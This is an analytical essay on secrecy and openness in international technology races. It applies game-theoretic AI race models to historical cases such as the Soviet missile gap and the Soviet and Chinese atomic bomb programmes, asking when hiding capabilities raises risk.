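Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their predictions with one historical case for each combination of gap and information. The ratings describe the risk taken by the state that was behind or thought it was.

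| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Private capabilities** | South Africa's nuclear programme: low risk | US–Soviet race for intercontinental missiles: high risk |
| **Public capabilities** | Space race: high risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

The space race is their example of how a public demonstration can start a contest between close rivals. President Eisenhower gave the American satellite project low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The United States put a satellite in orbit four months later, after a failed attempt in December. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, countries such as Argentina and Brazil have the technical ability to build nuclear weapons but choose not to race against states that are visibly far ahead.

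One case per cell can show that a mechanism is possible but not how common it is, especially when the same researchers built the theory and chose the cases. The outcomes also differ in kind. In the missile race, the "risk" was a rapid arms build-up by the United States, which wrongly believed it was behind. In the space race, the risk was mostly to crews, and the accident that Emery-Xu and colleagues mention, the loss of the shuttle Challenger, happened in 1986, long after the race to the Moon had ended. South Africa avoided a race by hiding its bombs, though it is not obvious which country would have raced against it.

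The treaty case has other explanations, some of which Emery-Xu and colleagues give. Members receive help with civilian nuclear technology, and a state that broke out would risk severe international retaliation. Either could keep a country from racing even if it did not know how far behind it was.

None of the four cases comes with an estimate of decisiveness, although in the theory the comparison between secrecy and openness depends on it. The direction of causation is also uncertain. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that racing itself promotes secrecy. If so, hidden programmes would often be reckless even if hiding them did not increase the danger.

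The atomic bomb is a more useful case because decisiveness seems to have changed during a single race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the American and British governments were far more certain that a bomb would work. The United States then spent heavily and tested the first bomb in July 1945, although some of its physicists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. But the United States had also entered the war by 1942, so enmity rose along with decisiveness, and we can't separate their effects in this case.

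The Manhattan Project was motivated partly by fear that Germany was secretly building a bomb. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. But better information about Germany did not make the project more cautious. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner cited by Emery-Xu and colleagues, noted that it went on taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

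### What if only one side is hiding?

In both models the rivals are equally well informed, whereas the usual worry is that a trailing state knows more about the leader than the leader knows about it. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave voluntary disclosure and spying to future work. Their limiting formulas still give a rough idea of what happens when the leader is certain about its rival's capability but wrong.

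If the trailing state has a capability of 0.2 but convinces the leader that it has 0.9, the leader lowers its safety from 0.89 to 0.11 and still wins. The trailing state's payoff drops from 0.089 to 0.011 because its bluff has frightened the leader into building a more dangerous AI.

Suppose that the trailing state has 0.9 but the leader believes it has 0.2. The leader chooses a safety of 0.89, which leaves it with a performance of 0.11. The trailing state can overtake it while keeping its own safety at almost 0.79, so its payoff is about 0.79 instead of 0.011. Hiding a real advance helps the trailing state this much in the example because it wins the race outright. But the calculation assumes that the leader is credulous. A leader that habitually assumed the worst would cut its safety whether the trailing state had 0.2 or 0.9.

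A leading state may also hurry for reasons unrelated to its foreign rival. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. In the model, once the market exceeds a critical size, firms race to build it even though achieving it has a negative expected value. If American companies are already racing each other for such reasons, openness in Beijing would slow them less than a two-state model suggests.

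### More than one winner

Both models also end with a single winner, but a shared finish is at least plausible. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which players act as governments and AI companies. Several teams often reached the most advanced form of AI at the same time. This evidence comes from the recollections of three people who ran the sessions, and the game's rules must have shaped what happened.

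If second place is nearly as good as first, enmity in the models' sense is low, and states have little temptation to cut corners on safety. But states may not believe in advance that second place is nearly as good. In the same sessions, the losing bloc often ended up using military force to stop the winner from deploying its system.

If both states finish, the loser's system can also cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues extend their model to cover this by letting the loser's precautions count for up to half of overall safety. Each state then takes fewer precautions, because it no longer gets their full benefit. When neither state knows its own or its rival's capabilities, enmity is 0.9 and both states' precautions count equally, the formula cuts the safety they choose by 45%, unless they would otherwise have had some to spare. Risk also rises in the other two information settings.

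### Do states that know they are behind give up?

The case for openness depends on a trailing state becoming more careful once it sees it can't win. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, gives a reason to doubt this. In its model, two states can see each other's technical knowledge, which grows over time. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version of a technology it can build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait and learn more.

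A trailing state that is very far behind, or only moderately hostile, usually waits. One that is hostile and fairly capable may gamble, because it sees that it will probably lose if it plays safe but could still win by taking a risk. In that situation, the danger falls when the trailing state catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues predict almost the reverse, that close rivals who can see each other are the most dangerous. The difference seems to come partly from the option to wait. Evenly matched rivals can each hope to learn more before they deploy, while a state that is behind may expect the race to end before it can learn more.

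There is also a little experimental evidence. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired 338 online participants, who played companies in a race. In each round, participants chose either safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them a higher immediate payment. Unsafe choices also raised the chance that a winner would lose all its earnings, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Everyone could see both players' progress and previous choices.

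Participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often than those who were ahead. The finding is tentative, because Fernández Domingos and Han found this pattern only after the hypotheses they had set out to test failed. When both players had just chosen safe development, the effect of being ahead was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Since everyone could see the gap, the experiment can't show whether hiding it would have helped.

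The clearest pattern was that participants copied each other. When one player made an unsafe choice, the other was more likely to make one in the next round, and safe choices encouraged safe play. This suggests that the effect of secrecy depends on what a state hides. If a government hides how carefully it tests its models, its rival has no safe conduct to copy, even if the government reveals how capable the models are. A trailing state could publish its precautions and keep its capability secret, but the leader would still need some way to check those precautions.

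In this experiment, an accident harmed only the player who caused it, whereas in the models a disaster harms both sides equally. AI probably falls between these cases, depending on the accident. An AI system that wrecks its developer's network mostly harms that developer, while one that spreads across the internet harms everyone. The more local the harm, the less a trailing state loses when its secrecy makes the leader careless.

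### Doubt about the technology

A leader may also be unsure whether the technology is possible at all. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, studies this doubt in a race for superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds people at almost everything. In its model, each of two states either pauses development, which is completely safe, or races, which carries a 15% chance of catastrophe if that state wins. Unlike in the earlier models, a catastrophe can be far worse than losing to the rival.

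Suppose that the leader is ahead by 0.2, the winner takes everything, and a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe victory is good. In the model, σ measures doubt about the technology. When σ is 0.1, the leader pauses and the trailing state races because it sees a chance to overtake. When σ is 0.2, racing no longer improves the trailing state's chances enough to justify the danger, so both states pause.

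This doesn't support secrecy, because σ represents doubt about the technology, not about what a rival is hiding. It enters the contest function exactly as 1 ÷ *m* does, so more doubt has the same effect as lower decisiveness. A trailing state can't create that doubt by refusing inspections, and both sides in this model know the capability gap exactly.

Roussel and colleagues leave the effect of uncertainty about the gap to future work. Following Armstrong and colleagues, they conjecture that this uncertainty would make a joint pause easier to sustain. Armstrong and colleagues' work is weak support for that claim, since it also found cases in which open capabilities were safer. Emery-Xu and colleagues found openness safer precisely when decisiveness is low, which is also when a pause is easiest to sustain. In their simulation, the safer option changed at an *m* of about 6. The two values of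 σ above correspond to an *m* of 10 and 5.

Even if doubt about capability did help, a pause would still require states to be open about what they were doing. For many parameter values in this model, each state prefers to pause if the other does and to race if the other races, so a leader that can't tell whether its rival has paused has little reason to pause. The trailing state would have to show that its largest computers were not training a new model. An inspection thorough enough to prove that might also reveal how far behind the state was, and Coe and Vaynman make the same argument about arms control in general.

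## What did secrecy about its missiles bring the Soviet Union?

In the late 1950s, the Soviet Union hid how few intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) it had, while its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, claimed that it was mass-producing them. ICBMs are rockets that can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another. American intelligence agencies overestimated the Soviet force for about four years, and politicians called the supposed Soviet lead the *missile gap*.

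The Soviet Union tested an ICBM first, in August 1957, but the United States deployed one first, in September 1959, and had far more long-range bombers. The Soviet Union was therefore behind, although many Americans believed it was ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues rate the episode as a high-risk race. There is a fairly full record of what the Soviet Union gained and lost by appearing stronger than it was.

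### The bomber gap

Foreigners could not visit most of the Soviet Union, and for most of the 1950s Western agencies had no spy with access to its missile programmes, as Bird and Bird recount in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the period. But American air attachés could watch air shows in Moscow, and on Aviation Day in July 1955 they counted 28 Bisons, a new bomber that might be able to reach the United States. Air Force analysts assumed that about twice as many existed, and by 1956 the official forecast was that the Soviet Union would have 500 long-range bombers within four or five years. There is a story that some of the planes at the show circled back and flew past again, but nobody has confirmed it, according to a chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan that Bird and Bird reprint.

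Later that month, at a summit in Geneva, President Eisenhower proposed Open Skies, under which the two countries would exchange plans of their military sites and let each other photograph them from the air. Khrushchev rejected it as a licence to spy. His refusal protected real secrets, including the location of bases that the United States would want to bomb, but it also left American analysts guessing what Soviet factories could produce.

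CIA economists found the mistake about bombers by reading tail numbers in photographs taken near the Moscow factory. The numbers ended only in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 or 30 to 34, so the factory was evidently building Bisons in batches of five. The Air Force had assumed batches of ten, which made its estimate of production about twice too high. According to Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, between 1955 and 1957 US intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have 700 to 800 heavy bombers, but it never had more than 150, plus about 50 that it used as tankers.

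Kaplan argues that the CIA won this dispute only because the Soviet Union launched a satellite. Analysts could now drop the bombers from their forecasts without changing their view of Soviet aims, because missiles could do the same job. The official forecast in November 1957 was 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier if the Soviet Union hurried. According to Kaplan, there was no solid evidence for this number, which the Air Force had carried over from its bomber forecast.

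### Sputnik, the Gaither report and Khrushchev's claims

The Soviet Union announced its ICBM test on 26 August 1957 and put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit on 4 October. Both achievements were real, but the missile, which Americans called the SS-6, was a poor weapon. It weighed about 500,000 pounds, needed a huge support site and could not hold its fuel for long. Soviet leaders seem to have decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for a smaller missile, but they kept that decision secret.

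The Soviets also announced successes and hid failures. In October 1960, a new missile exploded during its launch and killed or injured hundreds of people. The Soviet press never mentioned the explosion, and Moscow Radio blamed an air crash for the death of the commander of the missile forces. American launch failures were public and persuaded many Americans that their own programme was in trouble.

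Khrushchev then added a bluff to these achievements. In February 1959, he announced that the Soviet Union had organised the mass production of ICBMs, and he boasted that its factories turned out missiles like sausages. His son Sergei asked him at the time why he exaggerated. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* quotes his answer: "The important thing was that Americans believed in our power."

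President Eisenhower had asked a committee for advice on warning of an attack and protecting civilians. In November 1957, a month after Sputnik, it delivered the secret Gaither report. The report helped spread the view that Soviet missiles might soon be able to destroy the bombers of the Strategic Air Command, the main American nuclear force, on the ground. The committee's members did not know how weak the evidence for the missile forecasts was. The *Washington Post* revealed the report about a month later. An introduction to Livingston's *Soviet Progress vs. American Enterprise* gives the headline as "Secret report sees U.S. in grave peril" and links the report to the charge of a missile gap in the 1960 election.

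### Forecasts and actual numbers

*Closing the Missile Gap*, by the CIA officers Parkinson and Potter, provides the best record of the forecasts. The table also includes figures from Garthoff, the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) and a September 1961 estimate in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

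| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBMs forecast | Source of forecast | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | 100 missiles by mid-1959, up to 500 by mid-1961 | Garthoff | None in mid-1959 (Arms Control Association), 4 in 1961 (Garthoff) |
| February 1960 | 35 launchers by mid-1960, 140–200 by mid-1961 | Parkinson and Potter | 4 launchers on both dates (Parkinson and Potter) |
| August 1960 | For mid-1961: 50 (Army and Navy), 150 (CIA), 200 (Air Force) | *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* | 4 launchers (Parkinson and Potter) |
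| June 1961 | At that time: "a few" (Army and Navy), 50–100 launchers (majority), at least 120 (Air Force) | Parkinson and Potter | 4 launchers (Parkinson and Potter) |
| September 1961 | At that time: 10–25 launchers (majority), about 50 (Air Force) | State Department | 4 launchers in mid-1961 (Parkinson and Potter) |

The 1957 estimates counted missiles, while later ones concentrated on launchers, since a missile without a launcher is of little use at the start of a war. The February 1960 estimate, for example, allowed for 50 missiles but only 35 launchers by the middle of that year. The Arms Control Association says two missiles were actually deployed at the end of 1960, not four. The counts may differ because only one includes pads at the test range, but the forecasts were far too high by either count.

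The last estimate in the table was much better. It also predicted 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, and the actual number was 91.

### How analysts reached the worst case

Analysts could not enter Soviet factories, so the Air Force estimated each plant's floor space and assumed that managers used it efficiently and that output rose as workers gained experience. It used this method for bombers and later for missiles. It also assumed that the Soviet Union would open more plants once the first was running at its best. Each assumption was reasonable for a country that wanted as many weapons as it could build. In the February 1960 estimate, the low forecast was based on one missile plant and the high forecast on two.

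Analysts estimated how many weapons the Soviet Union wanted by *mirror-imaging*, which means assuming that a rival reasons as you would. American targeting studies suggested that an attacker would need about 500 bombers to destroy the important targets in the United States. Analysts assumed that Soviet planners had done the same calculation and intended to act on it. Analysts also expected the Soviet Union to deploy the SS-6 widely because it kept testing the missile.

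Comparisons with American practice sometimes cast doubt on a rapid Soviet missile buildup. The company that built the first American ICBM thought a missile needed at least 20 tests before it was ready, but by August 1958 the CIA had detected only six Soviet tests. Roland Inlow, who ran the CIA's missile branch, estimated from American experience that a force of 500 missiles would take up to 500,000 construction workers, but his analysts found no sign of construction on that scale. By February 1960, they had not identified a single operational launch site.

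The Air Force replied that the evidence existed but nobody had found it yet. U-2 spy planes had flown over the Soviet Union since 1956 but had photographed only part of the country. Day explains in *Of myths and missiles* that Air Force generals could always claim there were large numbers of missiles in the parts not yet photographed. Some officers in the Strategic Air Command claimed that the Soviet Union was hiding missiles in barns and medieval monasteries. Soviet secrecy made such claims impossible to disprove, and a failure to find missiles could even be taken as evidence that they were well hidden.

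The Air Force also stood to gain from high estimates. A large Soviet missile force would justify a large American one, whereas the Army and Navy would get a bigger share of the budget if the threat was small. Each service's forecasts matched its interests, although all three used much the same evidence. The Army and Navy forecasts were the most accurate, but not always for good reasons. The head of naval intelligence had worked on the American bomb and, according to Kaplan, could not believe that Soviet scientists could match it. Service interests also can't explain everything, because the State Department, which had no missiles to buy, sometimes sided with the high forecasts.

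Garthoff adds that all the estimators had a motive to err on the high side. They thought that underestimating the threat could lead to disaster, while overestimating it would only make the country spend more on defense than it needed to. They almost never considered that if the United States built more forces in response, the Soviet Union might build more too.

### Photographs and a spy

U-2 flights could settle questions about a particular site but not about a country as large as the Soviet Union. Soviet protests also made the flights politically difficult, and Eisenhower stopped them for 16 months at the height of the controversy. On 1 May 1960, Soviet air defences shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph suspected missile sites at Plesetsk and Yur'ya. Parkinson and Potter think its pictures would have cast doubt on the forecasts. By shooting it down, Soviet forces protected their secret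 but helped American belief in a missile gap last through an election year.

The United States next turned to satellites, which those defences could not reach. In August 1960, a satellite from the secret Corona programme returned its first film, which held more usable photography of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. The resolution was lower, but coverage mattered more, because analysts had to look nearly everywhere that missiles could be to prove that there were few. By September 1961, they had good coverage of more than half of the likely areas and had ruled out many suspected sites.

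A spy helped American analysts interpret their evidence. Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, told his British and American contacts in spring 1961 that the missile gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev had almost nothing behind his claims. His word alone was not enough to settle the question, and the official estimate in June still left open whether evidence was scarce because Soviet security was good or because there were few missiles. In photographs taken that summer, analysts identified the first real ICBM complexes, some of them still under construction, and in September the majority cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers.

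### Gilpatric's speech

On 21 October 1961, Deputy Defense Secretary Roswell Gilpatric told businessmen in Virginia that the United States was far stronger than the Soviet Union. President Kennedy had approved the speech. In excerpts printed in Time's *Our Real Strength*, Gilpatric said that American forces could do at least as much damage after a Soviet surprise attack as the Soviet Union could by striking first. The news report *Kennedy spokesman anyone who attacks U.S. will be destroyed* quotes him as saying that the Iron Curtain was "not so impenetrable" that Washington had to take Kremlin boasts at face value.

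Khrushchev could no longer threaten others with missiles he didn't have, because he now knew that the Americans knew he didn't have them. Gilpatric later linked the timing of the speech to the Berlin crisis and to discussions with NATO allies (*War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric*, American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986). In the speech, the United States, which was ahead, selectively disclosed what it knew without revealing its satellites.

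The speech left the Soviet Union worse off than if it had never bluffed, because both its weakness and its attempt to hide it were now public. The following year, Khrushchev sent medium-range missiles to Cuba, and many historians think he did so partly to make up for his shortage of ICBMs.

### What did the Soviet Union gain?

The Soviet Union's clearest gain was prestige, but most of it came from Sputnik, which was a real achievement. Secrecy added to that prestige by hiding Soviet failures and letting foreigners assume that a country able to launch a satellite must also have a large missile force.

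Berlin is the best test of whether the bluff could win concessions. The city lay inside East Germany, and Khrushchev wanted the American, British and French garrisons out of its western half. He gave the Western powers six months to accept a German peace treaty on his terms, and he made his claim about mass-producing missiles in February 1959, before the deadline expired. NATO stayed united, and his campaign faded in the first half of that year. He tried again in 1961, but the Western garrisons stayed. The United States reinforced its own garrison, called up about 150,000 reservists and challenged the bluff in Gilpatric's speech.

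Even the pressure Khrushchev did exert over Berlin rested partly on real weapons. In September 1961, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of NATO countries in Europe. Those missiles gave European governments good reason to fear a war over Berlin, however many ICBMs the Soviet Union had.

The bluff may also have helped deter an American attack, as deterrence by doubt would predict, but the evidence suggests that it added little to the deterrence that real Soviet weapons already provided. There is little sign that Eisenhower or Kennedy wanted to attack. After September 1961, the United States knew that the Soviet Union had very few ICBMs and knew where some of them were, yet it did not attack, even in the middle of a crisis over Berlin. This does not show that it would have held back without any deterrent,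 because Soviet bombers, submarines and medium-range missiles could still have done terrible damage in return.

Khrushchev probably also gained time, because he could skip the SS-6 and wait for a better missile without looking weak. But silence might have gained him the same time with fewer drawbacks.

### Did the bluff cause the American build-up?

In late 1957, the United States planned to have 65 Atlas missiles, its first ICBMs, ready by 1961. By 1967, it had 1,000 launchers for Minuteman missiles in underground silos, 656 launchers on Polaris submarines and about 600 long-range bombers, according to Defence Secretary McNamara's speech *Mutual Deterrence* (1967). The Soviet ICBM force levelled off at 209 launchers between 1963 and 1965. If the bluff caused this American build-up, it gave the Soviet Union a few years of apparent strength but left it facing a far larger American force.

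Some of the build-up was clearly a response to Soviet successes. Bird and Bird count about a dozen strategic attack programmes that the United States started or accelerated after the ICBM test and Sputnik. The United States would probably have reacted to those events even if Khrushchev had said nothing, because they proved that a Soviet missile could reach American cities.

A high estimate of Soviet strength did not automatically lead to a much larger American force. When critics began to warn of a missile gap in 1958, Eisenhower had an aide find out why the predicted bomber gap had never appeared. The aide reported that the bomber forecasts had rested on a factory that the Soviet Union never built and on production rates it never reached. Eisenhower then resisted demands for a much larger effort.

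Eisenhower's opponents had less information than he did, partly because of American secrecy. Senator Stuart Symington, who led the attack on his policy, heard mainly the Air Force's figures, from a former aide who now worked for the company that made the Atlas missile. Eisenhower would not tell Symington about the U-2. The RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, also received only the higher estimates. Its analysts tested their conclusions against an attack by 150 Soviet missiles and thought they were being cautious, unaware that some agencies expected only 50. American officials kept these secrets to protect their sources, but the secrecy made Khrushchev's bluff more convincing to those demanding more weapons.

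Kennedy ran for president in 1960 on the claim that the Soviet Union was moving ahead. Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, had briefed him in July. But the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have 150 launchers by the middle of 1961, so Kennedy would not have learned from an honest briefing that the missile gap was imaginary.

The timing of the American build-up under Kennedy is the strongest evidence against the simple explanation that fear of a missile gap caused it. Gilpatric told the broadcaster WGBH that by February or March 1961, he and McNamara had concluded that the gap was in America's favour. McNamara told reporters so, which embarrassed the White House. Congress nevertheless raised the defence budget three times that year. In the October speech that exposed the Soviet bluff, Gilpatric also announced faster deliveries of Polaris submarines and more production capacity for Minuteman.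 Shapley (2013), in *Promise and Power*, describes the military build-up from 1961 to 1964 as the largest in peacetime American history. Most of it came after the estimate of Soviet launchers had fallen to 25 or fewer.

Domestic politics explains part of this. Kennedy had promised more missiles, and the Air Force wanted several thousand. Shapley notes that the Pentagon's budget requests often started from what the chairman of the House Appropriations Committee wanted.

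Analysts also remained uncertain about the future after the missile gap had disappeared, because photographs could show existing missiles but Khrushchev's plans were still secret. In the September 1961 estimate, they still assumed that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred ICBMs, and judged that the Soviet Union could add 100 or even 150 launchers a year from about 1963. Even Penkovsky had warned that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles.

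By 1967, McNamara was defending a policy that depended less on such estimates. He said that American forces had to cope with a "worst plausible case", and that in a sense it did not matter whether the Soviet Union was seeking the ability to disarm the United States. A government that plans this way will build a large force whether its rival boasts or not.

The bluff therefore probably made the build-up start sooner and grow larger, but nobody can say by how many missiles. It made the threat believable while Congress, the services and a future president were forming their plans, and programmes of that size are hard to shrink once begun. The final number of missiles was well below what the Air Force had wanted, and Washington might have built still more if it had believed the forecasts of 1957 or 1960 for a few more years.

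### What silence did and what boasting did

Soviet secrecy was already tight before 1957, yet estimates of the missile programme were fairly good. Garthoff finds that between October 1954 and March 1957, US intelligence expected the first Soviet ICBMs to be ready for use in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. After the ICBM test and Sputnik, analysts brought the date forward to 1958 or 1959 and began to forecast hundreds of missiles. They changed their estimates because the Soviets had demonstrated a real ability, but with everything else hidden, they could not judge its scale.

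When the Soviet Union simply kept quiet, American analysts erred in both directions. They overestimated its submarines and expected aircraft carriers that it never built, but they underestimated its medium-range bombers and, in the early 1950s, the size of its army. This fits the idea that silence makes estimates less certain without biasing them up or down.

Khrushchev's boasts seem to have influenced analysts less than their fame suggests. The highest forecasts for 1961 date from 1957, more than a year before he claimed to be mass-producing ICBMs. The CIA accepted that claim as fact in June 1959, but in August a panel of outside experts noticed that the Soviet Union had carried out only 25 tests, not the 30 to 40 they had expected. They concluded that the programme was moving at a deliberate pace, and by February 1960 the forecast for mid-1961 had fallen from as many as 500 to at most 200.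 The boasts may still have slowed that decline, since a CIA paper supporting the June 1961 estimate lists Soviet statements among the evidence on Soviet plans (CIA, 1961).

The boasts probably did more harm outside the agencies, where people could not see how many tests there had been. A senator or newspaper reader who heard Khrushchev claim to be mass-producing missiles had little reason to doubt him, and Eisenhower could not publish the evidence that might have reassured them. Secrecy without the boasts would have given the critics less to quote. If the Soviet Union had accepted Open Skies, American photographs would have exposed the boasts much sooner.

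Open Skies would also have had a drawback for the Soviet Union, because the United States would have learned exactly where its handful of exposed launchers stood. Soviet leaders had a sound reason to hide those sites while their force was so small, but much less reason to claim that it was large, since the claim gave the United States a motive to build a large force of its own and to search harder for the Soviet missiles.

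## Did hiding a weapons programme protect weaker states from attack?

Khrushchev could bluff about missiles partly because the Soviet Union already had other nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. A state still working on its first bomb has no such protection, so a stronger rival may try to destroy the programme before it succeeds. The obvious defence is to hide the programme, as the Soviet Union, China and South Africa did. Iraq, by contrast, had destroyed its weapons long before 2003 but left its enemies unsure whether it had.

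| | What the state hid | What the stronger side believed | Did anyone consider force? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Soviet Union, 1945–1949** | How close it was to a bomb | A first bomb was most likely in 1953 | Some officers and public figures urged it, but the government did not adopt the idea | A test in August 1949, then an American build-up |
| **China, 1955–1964** | Its sites, method and progress | China would test a plutonium bomb, probably in 1964 or 1965 | Yes, and American planners drew up an air attack | A test in October 1964 and no attack |
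| **South Africa, 1970s–1989** | Six finished bombs | South Africa could build a bomb and might have done so | Possibly the Soviet Union | South Africa dismantled the bombs and disclosed them in 1993 |
| **Iraq, 1991–2003** | That it had no significant stocks | Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was reviving its nuclear programme | Yes | Invasion in March 2003 |

### The Soviet bomb

In 1945, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years to build an atomic bomb. The science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant expected it to take only three or four. By 1948, the CIA considered mid-1950 the earliest possible date and mid-1953 the most probable one, and it still held that view in the summer of 1949. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August that year.

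Moscow did not announce the test. An American weather plane picked up radioactive dust from it over the North Pacific a few days later, and President Truman told the public on 23 September. The Soviet news agency TASS then suggested that foreigners had noticed blasting for construction work, and claimed that the Soviet Union had possessed the secret of the bomb since 1947, two years before the test.

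Some Americans had wanted to prevent a Soviet bomb by force. Groves argued in early 1946 that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening Moscow with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. But the American government thought it had years left, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb before the government had to decide whether to attack.

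Late estimates can't fully explain why the United States didn't attack, because some of the loudest calls for preventive war came after the Soviet test. In August 1950, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews proposed in a public speech starting a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the White House disowned the speech. The next month, the Air Force suspended the head of its Air War College, who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites within a week. The Soviet Union then had only a handful of bombs, so the United States could still have attacked at fairly low nuclear risk, but it chose not to.

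An American attack would have been difficult before 1949 too. The United States had only about 13 bombs in mid-1947, and the Soviet army could have responded by occupying much of Western Europe. Secrecy probably did more to delay an American build-up than to prevent an attack. In January 1950, five months after the Soviet test, Truman ordered work on the far more powerful hydrogen bomb to continue. With a better estimate of Soviet progress, he might have made that decision sooner.

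### China before its first test

Mao Zedong authorised China's nuclear weapons programme in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over islands in the Taiwan Strait. His government did not announce any of its nuclear institutes or plants, and even people inside the programme used names such as "Plant 404". Several sites were so far inland that American U-2 spy planes had trouble reaching them. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to show how American analysts assessed the programme and what officials considered doing about it.

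A bomb needs either plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and the analysts wrongly assumed that China would use plutonium because earlier nuclear powers had started with it. In March 1963, a U-2 photographed a plant at Baotou that resembled a French plutonium plant, so they concluded that it contained a plutonium reactor. It actually made nuclear fuel components. China was enriching uranium at Lanzhou, in a building that American officials thought could hold only about 1,800 of the 4,000 stages needed for weapons-grade material. The plant was within months of producing enough for a bomb. Taiwan's intelligence services reported that it was already operating, but apparently nobody in Washington believed them.

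The gaps in this picture also made officials anxious. A July 1963 estimate gave early 1964 as the first likely date for a test, and late 1964 or 1965 if China ran into normal difficulties. But the analysts could not rule out that China had a second plutonium reactor they had not found, in which case a test could come "at any time".

One adviser recalled that President Kennedy expected a Chinese nuclear test to be perhaps the worst event of the 1960s. William Foster, who directed the US arms control agency, remembered him thinking aloud about sending an anonymous plane to destroy China's nuclear facilities, since there were only a couple of them. In July 1963, Kennedy told his envoy Averell Harriman to find out whether Khrushchev would take action against the programme or accept American action. Historians disagree about whether Kennedy meant a military strike. Khrushchev showed no interest,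 and said that China would become more restrained once it had nuclear weapons.

American officials then considered acting without Moscow. In September, Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, proposed a commando raid using American transport. Kennedy doubted that 300 to 500 men could fly as far as Baotou without being shot down. In December, after Kennedy's death, the Joint Chiefs of Staff finished a plan for a conventional air attack. It required so many flights that they proposed studying a nuclear attack on the same targets. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser to both Kennedy and his successor, Lyndon Johnson, later dismissed these discussions as talk without serious planning. The documents contradict his claim about the planning, but they don't show whether either president would have ordered an attack.

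Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued against an attack in a study of October 1963. He wrote that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of military power in Asia, because the United States could strike China and China could not strike American territory in return. American officials also understood why China wanted the bomb. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, the State Department acknowledged in a major study that month that the bomb had "direct military value" in deterring attacks on Chinese territory.

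In April 1964, Johnson considered the practical difficulties of attacking China's nuclear programme. The United States might not find all the targets. Even a successful attack would gain perhaps four or five years, after which China would probably have rebuilt underground. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in East Asia, and foreign governments would condemn an unprovoked attack. Secrecy caused only the uncertainty about targets, and the other objections would have applied even if Washington had known where every target was.

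But that uncertainty could have mattered a great deal. Johnson thought a team from Taiwan might be able to destroy Baotou, but that would have left the uranium plant at Lanzhou intact. If other plants also had to be destroyed, he wrote, the attacks would need to be nearly simultaneous, which would be hard to manage. So China's secrecy gave some protection against a small covert raid, the option Johnson considered most politically feasible.

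In August 1964, satellite photographs showed a tower at Lop Nur, in western China, and analysts concluded that the site could be ready for a test within two months. But they expected no test before the end of the year, because they could not see where China would get enough plutonium. While they were revising their views, President Johnson was running for election and wanted to avoid a confrontation, and Moscow still refused to help. China tested a uranium bomb on 16 October. Officials continued to discuss force for some months, but the most senior of them now thought it an option only if China first committed a major act of aggression.

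### How soon will the bomb be ready?

Timing is central to both the Soviet and Chinese cases, and to *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016). In its model, one state can invest in a nuclear programme while another gets imperfect information about its progress. If the two have not made a deal, the second state attacks only when a bomb seems imminent.

Waiting makes sense for a potential attacker because war is destructive and many programmes stall. But a state that waits may miss an advance and find out only after the bomb is built, or it may attack because it wrongly believes a bomb is near. Bas and Coe report that a programme's progress and intelligence estimates of that progress explain most dealings between states seeking the bomb and their potential attackers. As Emery-Xu and colleagues put it in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International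 Technology Races*, a programme's estimated time to completion predicts preventive war better than its existence does.

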